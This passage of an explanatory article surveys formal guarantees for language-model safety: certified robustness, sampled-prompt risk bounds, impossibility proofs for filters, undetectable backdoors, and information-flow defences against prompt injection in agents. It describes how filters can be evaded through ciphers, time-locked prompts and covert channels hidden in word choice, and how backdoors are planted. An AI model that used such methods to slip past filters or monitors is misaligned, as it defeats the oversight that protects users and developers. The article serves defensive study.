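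They state that their certificates don't cover attacks such as Crescendo, in which the attacker starts with innocent questions and gradually steers the conversation towards a harmful request. Crescendo has succeeded almost every time against commercial models in fewer than ten turns.

### Attackers who control only part of the input

Some attackers are limited to small changes. Suppose a company uses a classifier to sort news pages by subject, and each page allows one reader comment of up to 20 words. The attacker can write the comment but not the article. Somebody else supplies the starting text, as in the certificate's game, and the website's software enforces the limit. A certificate covering 20 inserted words would be a security guarantee for that page.

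The guarantee would require random deletion to remove about 97% of the words, leaving the classifier only about 3% to work with. If the company can tell which words belong to the comment, removing them before classifying the page is much simpler. A certificate is useful when an attacker's words are mixed with legitimate text and nobody can separate them.

An attacker often controls only a small part of the training data, for example by planting text on a few websites, while the rest comes from honest sources. The voting certificates described earlier fit this threat model well, because they assume the attacker can write anything in a limited number of examples. The developer still needs evidence that real attackers can't control more examples than the certificate allows.

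### Certified accuracy is an average

Certified accuracy, which most papers report, is the share of test inputs for which the guarantee holds, not a bound for every input. It limits the attacker's success rate if the starting input is drawn at random from the same source as the test set. Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of film reviews against synonym substitutions. If an attacker receives a random review and may swap its words for listed synonyms, they can therefore get a wrong classification at most about 26% of the time, allowing for some error from the size of the test set.

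The 74.2% gives no protection if the attacker can choose the review, because the attacker will choose one without a certificate. A missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists, but the classifier was wrong on nearly all of those reviews after the automated search for attacks.

Average radii also hide the weak cases, and an attacker who chooses the request cares only about the smallest radius. Chen and colleagues certified an average radius of about two substitutions for a GPT-4o filter. That could mean that every request has a radius of two, or that half have a radius of four and half have a radius of zero.

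### Certificates for inputs that are already attacked

A certificate gives a distance within which a prompt's label stays the same, but it doesn't show that the label is right. A service that computes a certificate for each prompt as it arrives, and rejects any prompt that doesn't get one, can therefore still accept harmful prompts, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. If an attacker has already got a harmful prompt labelled safe, that prompt can have a certificate too, and the certificate then proves that small changes won't correct the mistake. The paper calls this problem "detection without distinction".

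Their simplest example is a classifier that gives every input the same label with a score of 0.75. Under Gaussian smoothing, every input gets a certified radius of 0.67*σ*. A safety filter that labelled everything safe would likewise be certified on every input. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) had already shown the problem on images, using large changes to produce misclassified pictures with "spoofed" certificates.

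Suppose two texts of equal length have different labels and certified radii of *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> substitutions. They must differ in more than *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> positions, because otherwise some text between them would lie within both radii and need both labels. If both radii are six, an attacker has to replace at least 13 words to turn one text into the other, which someone who can rewrite the whole prompt can easily do.

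A certified radius of six substitutions is an obstacle to an attacker who can make at most six. If the prompt that arrives has this certificate, the original is at most six substitutions away and has the same label, so no attack has changed the label. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant when the attacker is known to be limited in this way, although it may have been wrong from the start. Their theorem therefore doesn't undermine the guarantee against limited attackers. But nobody can infer from the certificate that the attacker was limited.

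The attacker may also measure distance differently from the certificate. Cullen and colleagues prove that a certificate for one distance can leave large gaps under another. For example, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Changing each number by one step on the usual 256-level scale is invisible, but it moves the picture an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5, outside a certified radius of 1.0.

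They also warn that certificates can help attackers. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), an earlier paper by Cullen and others, describes an attack that uses certificates to avoid searching where no successful change exists. It found the smallest changes 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced their median size by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted people. That would slow some attackers, but a guarantee shouldn't depend on it, since anyone with a copy of the classifier can compute the certificates. The attack doesn't break any certificate, because every change it finds lies outside the certified radius.

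Cullen and colleagues' broadest objection is that certificates may provide "security theater", because users who hear the word "guarantee" might neglect other protections. They agree that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the false confidence to do more harm. They support this prediction about users' behavior mainly by comparison with differential privacy, where companies can use a formal guarantee as advertising, and not with a study of people who rely on certified classifiers. Stating the permitted changes next to the radius would remove much of the danger.

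### What certificates are good for

A certificate covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they fall within its stated set. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that this ends the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and others break it. The paper also treats resistance to small changes as a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. That seems reasonable, because a filter that an attacker can defeat by changing two irrelevant words is unlikely to stop someone who can change every word.

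Test results, by contrast, depend on how well the tester built the attack. Chen and colleagues attacked a Llama 3 model protected by a filter for improbable text. Their attack succeeded 88% of the time within 100 search steps. When they removed the code that made the search split text into tokens exactly as the defended model does, the success rate fell to 9.3%. A tester who made that mistake would have concluded that the defence stops nine attacks in ten. A certificate can't be wrong for this reason, because computing it doesn't involve an attack.

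This matters most for defences that make random choices. Such a defence may score well only because its randomness hinders the search for attacks, as Chen and colleagues suspected of the ones they tested. If the certified radius is much shorter than the attacks in the test, the proof doesn't support the score.

Anyone with the model can also check a certificate by repeating the calculation, and if the method uses no random sampling, they should get exactly the same answer.

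### Bounds from sampled prompts

Some researchers drop the distance limit. They define a distribution of prompts, test the model on a random sample, and use the results to bound the failure rate over the whole distribution. *Lumos* (2025) gives the example of a claim that a system responds safely with probability at least 0.99 to prompts from a distribution designed to elicit harm. Such a claim can cover fluent jailbreaks, role-play, or anything else the tester can generate.

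Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts independently and the model fails on none of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

> (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099

The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three divides three by the number of trials, which here gives 1%. Doctors use it when a treatment has caused no complications so far. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

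The trials have to be independent. If the tester wrote ten prompts and reworded each one 30 times, and the model treats all versions of a prompt alike, the test has only ten independent trials and the upper bound is 26%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test with no failures supports a lower failure rate over a higher one. With 520 prompts, such a result favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. Even 100,000 prompts with no failures can't provide 2-to-1 evidence that a developer has halved a failure rate of one in 100,000. Kaur concludes that tests of ordinary size are adequate for common failures but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

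Testing a larger sample of prompts doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses the prompt, because the test bounds the average failure rate and the attacker needs only one prompt that works. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 reliably jailbreaks the model. A test with 300 random prompts will miss all such prompts 74% of the time, and the tester will correctly report a failure rate below 1%. An attacker who finds one of these prompts will still succeed every time they use it.

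The bound does carry over to an attacker whose prompts resemble the tester's closely enough. If the attacker is never more than *M* times as likely as the tester to pick any given prompt, then:

> attacker's success rate ≤ *M* × (failure rate in the tester's distribution)

With a failure rate of 1%, this bound becomes useless once *M* reaches 100. If an attacker always sends one prompt that the tester would have drawn once in a million times, *M* is one million.

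Skilled attackers provide better evidence than random prompts. Kaur imagines a team that would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single failed campaign by that team is 9-to-1 evidence that the system is acceptable. Matching that evidence with random prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if the unsafe system failed on 0.1% of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.05%. But nobody knows a real team's success rates this precisely, so a failed campaign is evidence and not a proved bound.

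### Certifying the risk of a conversation

*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applies sampling to conversations. The researchers took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, a standard test collection, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote related but less openly harmful questions, and the researchers kept 100. A simulated attacker then asked five of them in a row.

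They defined four ways to choose the five questions. One picks them at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak prompt. Two pick a chain of related questions, and one of these requires the last question to be close to the harmful goal. The fourth tends to move closer to the goal after the model answers and further away after it refuses.

For each goal and each method, they sampled 50 conversations, and GPT-4o judged whether any reply achieved the goal. They then computed a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a harmful reply. The table gives the median lower and upper limits for chains that end close to the goal:

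| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 1.3% to 16.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 10.6% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.5% to 24.3% | 30.9% to 59.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.5% to 45.7% | 43.2% to 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9% to 50.8% | 54.3% to 81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 43.2% to 71.8% | 53.3% to 80.5% |

The highest figures were for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, with random questions and added jailbreaks, where the interval ran from 72.1% to 93.5%.

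The lower limits are more useful than the upper limits. If an attacker who picks prepared questions at random succeeds at least 54% of the time, one who chooses them carefully can do at least as well. A high lower limit therefore proves that the model is insecure, apart from errors by the judge and the 5% allowance for sampling. A low upper limit doesn't prove that it is secure, because a real attacker can write questions that aren't among the 100. The upper limits here couldn't have been very low anyway, since even 50 conversations without a harmful reply give an upper limit of 7.1%.

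*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) removes one source of uncertainty by calculating bounds on the probability of a bad reply to each prompt instead of sampling replies. The program starts with no replies checked, so the probability of an acceptable reply could be anywhere from 0 to 1. It repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished reply and uses the model to calculate the probability of every possible next token. A fixed checking program then checks each finished reply. The probability of an acceptable reply is added to the lower bound, and the probability of an unacceptable one is subtracted from the upper bound. The bounds are valid whenever the program stops.

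Wadhwa and colleagues still sampled the prompts at random, drawing 300 for each task by combining requests with adversarial system prompts. On a privacy task, they found with 95% confidence that for each of five open-weight models, at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution had more than a 10% chance of making the model leak an email address. Anyone with the weights can reproduce the figure or compute it for a different distribution.

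Unlike the sampled upper limits, the bound for a single prompt holds even if an attacker chose that prompt. On a toxicity task, Wadhwa and colleagues certified 142 of the 300 prompts as safe for Qwen3-4B, meaning that the model's reply to each is acceptable at least 90% of the time. The certification covers only those 142 prompts and replies of up to 32 tokens. An attacker can still use any other prompt, or resend one of the 142 until the model gives a toxic reply.

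## Which guarantees have been proved impossible?

No certificate with a distance limit covers an attacker who can write any prompt, and tests on sampled prompts can't bound that attacker's success either. Several researchers have tried to prove that no defence of a given kind could stop such an attacker.

Impossibility theorems need the same careful reading as guarantees. If every model had harmful prompts that no filter could catch, every chatbot's filter would be insecure. It is a much weaker claim that only some models have such prompts. In that case no filter could be guaranteed to work for every model, but a filter might still protect a particular chatbot. People summarise both claims as "filters are impossible".

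### Rules that no program can check

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this to nearly every question about what a program computes. A checker can still be right about many programs.

In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to safety filters. If "malware" depends on what a program does when it runs, no filter can block all malware and allow all other code. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) has a similar result for guardrails that decide which programs an agent may run.

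*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives the condition under which an output filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one. The paper defines a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts and assumes that the model can produce any text. Such a filter exists if and only if some program can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it.

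If such a program exists, it can serve as the filter. Conversely, anyone with a perfect filter can use it to decide about any text by searching through prompts and random choices until the model produces that text, then checking whether the filter blocks it.

If no program can filter texts perfectly, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts, because someone could fix a finite number of errors by adding a list of corrections. A filter that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

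Infinitely many errors can still be rare. A filter that is wrong about exactly one text of each length makes infinitely many errors, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it is wrong about only one in 10<sup>100</sup> of the texts that are 20 tokens long. The theorem rules out a filter that is both perfectly safe and perfectly useful. Perfect safety alone is still possible, because a filter can block everything.

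Real chatbots also have a maximum reply length, so the number of possible replies is finite. A program could in principle store a list of all the forbidden ones, so the impossibility proof no longer applies. Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, for a similar reason. But nobody could write or store a list of every forbidden reply, and judging what a program will do is hard in practice, as virus detection shows.

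Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about meaning or effects include a tolerated error rate for a specified use and adversary. Exact enforcement remains possible for simpler rules, such as a list of banned phrases or a list of actions that a monitor must stop.

### Does every set of guardrails have a gap?

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the stronger claim that every set of guardrails has some prompt that defeats it. NIST, where Vassilev is a scientist, announced the result in June 2026 as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts.

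The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a given prompt:

1. Choose a number *n*. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, so some forbidden prompts need a longer program.
2. Suppose the guardrails could prove this about a particular forbidden prompt *x*.
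3. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it finds such a proof, and prints the prompt.
4. This program has a fixed part plus about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits to store *n*. For large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits, but it prints a prompt that supposedly needs a longer program.

The contradiction means the guardrails can never prove the statement in step 2, although it is true of some prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

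That conclusion doesn't follow. The guardrails can't prove how long a program must be to print *x*, but they only have to recognise that *x* is forbidden. For example, a simple text search perfectly enforces a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb". Vassilev's argument applies to this policy too, and it produces a prompt containing "bomb" about which the text search can't prove the statement in step 2, but the search still blocks that prompt. Step 3 even requires a program that can list the forbidden prompts one by one.

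Vassilev also gives a version for models with a limited prompt length. It relies on the same statement about program length, so it has the same gap.

Even if the conclusion were right, it would show only that a successful prompt exists. Vassilev points out that the proof gives attackers no method of finding one. NIST therefore recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding an attack take more resources than attackers have. That is good advice, but the evidence for it is the long record of successful jailbreaks rather than this theorem.

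### Output in code

A user can ask a model to write its reply in a cipher. Glukhov and colleagues argue that this defeats any output filter that judges meaning, even when replies have a maximum length. They reason that if a text is forbidden, an encoded version should be forbidden too whenever the recipient can decode it.

The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes, and that the filter has access only to the output, with no information about which codes the user knows. For any permitted text, such as a cake recipe, and any forbidden text, such as instructions for a bomb, there is a code that swaps the two. A model that uses this code to send the bomb instructions will output the cake recipe. The output is the same whether the user will read it as a recipe or decode it, so the filter must block the recipe. The same argument applies to every other permitted text,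 so the filter has to forbid everything or nothing.

A program can still enforce any finite list of forbidden texts. But under Glukhov and colleagues' definition, whether a text is forbidden depends on who receives it, so no fixed list is correct for every user.

The assumption about the user is very strong. A code that turns a particular cake recipe into bomb instructions has to contain those instructions, so someone who knows the code already has them and learns nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would normally need a code that works without knowing the answer, such as shifting every letter by three. But the output of such a code usually looks like gibberish, which a filter could block. This would inconvenience honest users who want encrypted or compressed text, but it would not affect ordinary replies.

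The attack described earlier, in which a model sends forbidden text one bit at a time by choosing between two replies, is more convincing because the user doesn't need to know the text and each reply looks innocent. But the recipient still has to be able to decode the replies, so the attack achieves nothing if the output goes to an ordinary program that doesn't know the code.

A filter that reads the prompt as well might notice the encoding instructions. Glukhov and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover such filters.

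### Hiding a prompt from a faster filter

Prompt filters usually have to run faster and use less computation than the model they protect. A cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle exploits such a difference. It is quick to make, but it hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation.

The best-known design, which Rivest and others published in 1996, uses repeated squaring. The maker multiplies two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a starting number *r*. The key to the message is:

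> *r*<sup>2<sup>*t*</sup></sup> mod *n*

This means squaring *r* a total of *t* times and keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. The maker can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2<sup>*t*</sup> with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

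If the primes are 7 and 11, *n* is 77. With *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver squares ten times modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. If the primes have about 300 digits and the solver has to do a trillion squarings, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications.

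*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses these puzzles to prove a limit on prompt filters. Its main theorem is that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any program that writes sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there exist a model and an attacker that defeat every filter much faster than the model. The attacker's prompts make the model produce harmful output, and no such filter can tell them from the innocent ones.

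The construction works as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the key from a time-lock puzzle. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits.
2. The attacker runs the program that writes innocent prompts, but supplies these bits wherever the program would make a random choice. For example, if "poem" and "story" are equally likely, a 0 might select "poem" and a 1 "story".
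3. The result is an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a poem about autumn.
4. The model works backwards from the wording to recover the bits. It then solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

A fast filter that could recognise these prompts could also distinguish an unsolved puzzle from random bits, which the assumption rules out.

Ordinary models don't carry out the fourth step. Ball and colleagues designed a model that does, by adding the decoding procedure to an existing model, and they accept that its behaviour is contrived. Their theorem shows that no fast prompt filter can be secure for every possible model. It doesn't show that the filter on any actual chatbot can be bypassed. So if a company buys a model it doesn't trust and hopes to make it safe with such a filter, any guarantee for the filter has to include an assumption about the model.

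Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that people had considered a theoretical edge case. The example is a reason to take such results seriously, but it isn't evidence that current models will decode hidden puzzles.

Two further theorems cover slower filters, at the price of more cooperation between the model and the attacker:

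| What the model and attacker have | Prompt filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No shared secret | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| A shared secret key | Every efficient filter | One-way functions exist |
| A public key, which the filter also knows, and a matching secret key in the model | Every efficient filter | Public-key encryption exists |

"Efficient" means the filter's running time grows at most polynomially. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. In the last two cases, someone has to put a secret key into the model, so those two theorems describe a sabotaged model.

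Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that later work has found that the difference in computing power between filters and models also matters for deployed filters. The article's title is broader than the theorem, which concerns specially constructed models.

The main theorem leaves several defences possible. A filter could use as much computation as the model or examine the model's internal workings. It could also read the model's replies, because the model constructed in the proof answers the hidden request in plain text.

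### When the filter can't see the harm

Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters. It concerns cases where harm is not easy to recognise, since they accept that a filter is trivial to build when it is. Their example is a complex business plan that reduces costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain characteristics.

In their setup, a "harmfulness oracle" assigns each output a level of harm, which represents what would happen in the real world. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this oracle. They prove that for every harmless model *M*, there exist another model *M*′ and a harmfulness oracle such that the oracle rates the outputs of *M*′ as harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from the outputs of *M*. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, again assuming that time-lock puzzles exist.

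The proof reuses the earlier construction. *M*′ hides a time-locked message in the random choices that determine its wording, and the puzzle that locks the message takes too long for any efficient filter to solve. The oracle counts an output as harmful if it contains such a message. One of two ordinary cake recipes could therefore count as harmful only because of the message hidden in its wording.

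Villa and colleagues object that this lets the attacker change the definition of harm as well as the model. The new model and the new oracle communicate through a covert channel that the filter can't read. In their own security game, the validity predicate stays the same whatever the attacker does. They add that the construction fails their completeness requirement without any attack, because *M*′ produces harmful results even for innocent prompts.

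The objection correctly limits what the theorem means. If a developer fixes a definition of harm, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, the theorem doesn't show that a model can hide those instructions from a filter that looks for them. The theorem still proves that no efficient output filter can be secure under every possible definition of harm. A guarantee therefore has to name a definition that the filter can evaluate.

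### Defences that rewrite the prompt

Some defences rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of rejecting it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on such defences. They give every prompt *x* a danger score *f*(*x*) and count it as safe if the score is below a threshold *τ*. The defence *D* turns each prompt into another prompt, *D*(*x*). It can't have all three of these properties:

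- **Continuity:** similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- **Preserved utility:** *D* leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- **Completeness:** every rewritten prompt is safe, so *f*(*D*(*x*)) < *τ* for every *x*.

The theorem assumes that the score is also continuous, that there are both safe and unsafe prompts, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece.

In a simple example, prompts are points on a line from 0 to 1, a prompt's danger score is its position, and the threshold is 0.5. The defence has to leave 0.4, 0.49 and 0.4999 where they are. Because it is continuous, it also has to leave 0.5 where it is. But 0.5 isn't below the threshold, so the defence isn't complete.

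In this example, the only unavoidable failure is a prompt exactly at the threshold. If "safe" included a score of 0.5, the defence could move every higher point to 0.5 and have all three properties. Bhatt and colleagues also prove a stronger theorem, in which some prompts stay above the threshold after rewriting, but it applies only if the danger score rises faster near the boundary than the defence can lower it. They advise developers to set the threshold low enough that behaviour at the threshold is harmless.

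A proof assistant has checked the theorems, so the open question is whether their assumptions fit text. Under Hamming or edit distance, two different texts are always at least one step apart. Every way of rewriting texts is therefore continuous, and the space of texts isn't connected, so the main theorem doesn't apply to the prompts that people type.

Bhatt and colleagues respond that you can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of measured scores, and that their theorem holds for every such surface. That is correct, but the point where the defence fails may not correspond to any text. Suppose the only prompts on the line are at 0.2 and 0.9. A defence that leaves 0.2 alone and changes 0.9 to 0.2 makes both safe. A continuous defence for the whole line would still fail at 0.5, but there is no prompt at that point.

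Their own experiments include a case like this. They scored prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, placed the scores on a grid and simulated several defences on the 82 cells they had filled. One defence could move a prompt to a safer cell up to eight steps away, and it left no cell unsafe. A smooth defence left 68 unsafe, but Bhatt and colleagues had designed it to have little effect on how dangerous prompts were. The theorem also doesn't cover blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, or output filters, which include most of the filters companies use.

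Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets, which needs no continuity and does apply to text. If a defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must turn two different prompts into the same prompt. Suppose it changes "How do I build a bomb?" to "How do I bake bread?". It leaves the second question unchanged, so both prompts reach the model as "How do I bake bread?".

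Bhatt and colleagues describe this as the way the defence works, and it is hardly a weakness, since the defence's purpose is to replace harmful prompts with harmless ones. It does mean that any code that records or investigates attacks has to read the prompt before the defence rewrites it.

Ball and colleagues prove another result about rewriting, this time for text, using watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's random word choices that show which model wrote a text. Suppose a watermark survives every edit of a certain kind, such as replacing a few words. Then some attacker can write innocent-looking prompts that make some model produce harmful output even after an efficient filter has made edits of that kind. The model is again a special construction. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that make larger changes, because replacing the whole prompt would remove any hidden pattern,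 along with the user's request.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

All these defences assume that the developer is honest or that a filter can contain a dishonest model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases someone who receives a finished model has no practical way to check it for sabotage.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision. It can then sell customers a service that alters a few unimportant digits of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the bank approves it.

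One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can verify. The sabotaged classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid signature and changes its answer if so. Without the key, the bank cannot feasibly find an application on which the sabotaged and honest classifiers differ, however many it tests. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help it produce another.

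This hides the backdoor only from people who can't look inside the model. A second construction hides it even from people who can inspect all the weights and training data. The dishonest company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, and cheats only in choosing the numbers that are supposed to be random. If certain problems about lattices are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for a method called random Fourier features, and prove a similar result, under a different assumption, for networks with a single hidden layer. They don't prove it for language models, which are much more complicated.

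For the models it covers, the theorem means that inspection can't establish the absence of a backdoor. It also limits certification. Suppose an honest classifier resists all small changes to its inputs, and a sabotaged one looks identical but has its output altered by some small change to any input. An efficient method that certified the honest classifier would also wrongly certify the sabotaged one.

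Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it certifies a new classifier, which takes a vote over the delivered classifier's outputs on noisy copies of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this as a way to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. It works if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes to the input can be. But an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can plan for larger changes, and adding enough noise to stop those may make the classifier useless.

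Goldwasser and colleagues consider two other remedies. The bank could require a mathematical proof that the company ran the training correctly, with random numbers that the bank supplied. This requires much more computation from the company than ordinary training, and it doesn't help if the bank also relies on the company to choose the training method. The bank could instead train the model a little further to try to destroy the backdoor, but they show that backdoors based on signatures can survive this.

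An attacker who can only poison the training data is weaker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule affects training only through labels that mark some examples as triggers. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it too by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

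Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. Both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, but neither did better than chance when recovering the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem. The result is consistent with the 2022 constructions, where the attacker controls the random numbers or the model itself. It also assumes that the defender has already collected examples of triggers, which is difficult if they are rare.

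It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, do this with methods inspired by random self-reducibility, which means that one can work out the answer for any input from the answers for random inputs. Suppose the correct answer *f*(*x*) is always a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. For any random *r*:

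> *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

The defender picks a random *r*, asks the model about *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query on its own is random, so an attacker who chose *x* to activate the backdoor has no control over either query. If the model is wrong on at most 1% of random inputs, the result is right at least 98% of the time, and the defender can repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the most common result.

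The defender doesn't need to see the model's weights, but the correct answers must follow a suitable rule, such as a weighted sum. No such rule is known for deciding whether a prompt is harmful, and a language model's answers to random strings of tokens would be little help in working out how it should answer a particular question.

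## What can be guaranteed if the model is assumed to obey the attacker?

A developer who can't make a model resist every attack can still limit what an agent does, because the software that carries out its tool calls can refuse them. The developer can therefore assume that the model will obey any instruction it reads, including an attacker's, and try to prove a guarantee about the calls the software allows. The impossibility results for filters don't rule this out, because the software can enforce simple rules about actions without judging whether a text is harmful.

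Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers agent designers the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or because of a prompt injection. Many products handle this risk by asking a person to approve important actions. Microsoft objects that relying on approvals scales poorly, makes people less vigilant and removes the autonomy that makes agents useful.

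### One task in CaMeL and FIDES

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. An attacker has sent one of those emails, with instructions to send the top email in the inbox to an outside address. An ordinary agent chooses its next tool call after reading the emails, so the attacker's text can influence that choice.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, settles which calls the agent will make before any model reads the emails. It uses two language models. A planning model sees the user's request but no untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. The task runs as follows:

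1. The planning model turns the request into a short program: fetch the emails, get a summary from the quarantined model, send the summary to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the emails and tags them with their origin and the people who may read them.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the interpreter gives it the tags of the emails it came from.
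4. Before sending the summary, the interpreter checks its tags against a policy.

The attacker's instruction reaches only the quarantined model. Even if that model obeys, it can only return text, and no line of the program sends anything to the outside address. The attacker can still influence what the summary says.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets a model choose tool calls one at a time but labels all the data the agent handles. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything computed from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people who may read every source may read the result.

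The same task runs differently in FIDES:

1. The user's request is trusted, so the conversation starts out trusted.
2. The model calls the tool that reads emails. Adding the emails to the conversation would make it untrusted, so FIDES stores them in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model asks a quarantined model to summarise that variable. The summary is also untrusted and goes into another variable.
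4. The model calls the sending tool with the manager's address and the name of the summary variable.
5. A runtime monitor checks the labels. The choice of tool and the recipient must be trusted, but the message may contain untrusted text. The call passes, and the software sends the summary.

If the model had opened the first variable and read the emails, the monitor would have treated its next call as untrusted and blocked it, whether or not the emails contained an attack. The defence therefore doesn't depend on detecting attacks.

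Confidentiality labels can also prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures, has also written. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without asking. The label would be the same if the reply were only "thank you", because FIDES doesn't determine which email influenced the model.

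Some tasks require the agent to act on what an email says, for example by adding a meeting to the calendar if the sender asks for one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and show the planning model only that answer. One bit can't carry an instruction to forward the inbox, so a policy may accept the answer. An attacker can still force a "yes" and choose the details of the meeting.

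### How many tasks the agents still complete

AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests agents on simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, with and without prompt injections. Costa and colleagues ran its 97 user tasks with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
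| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

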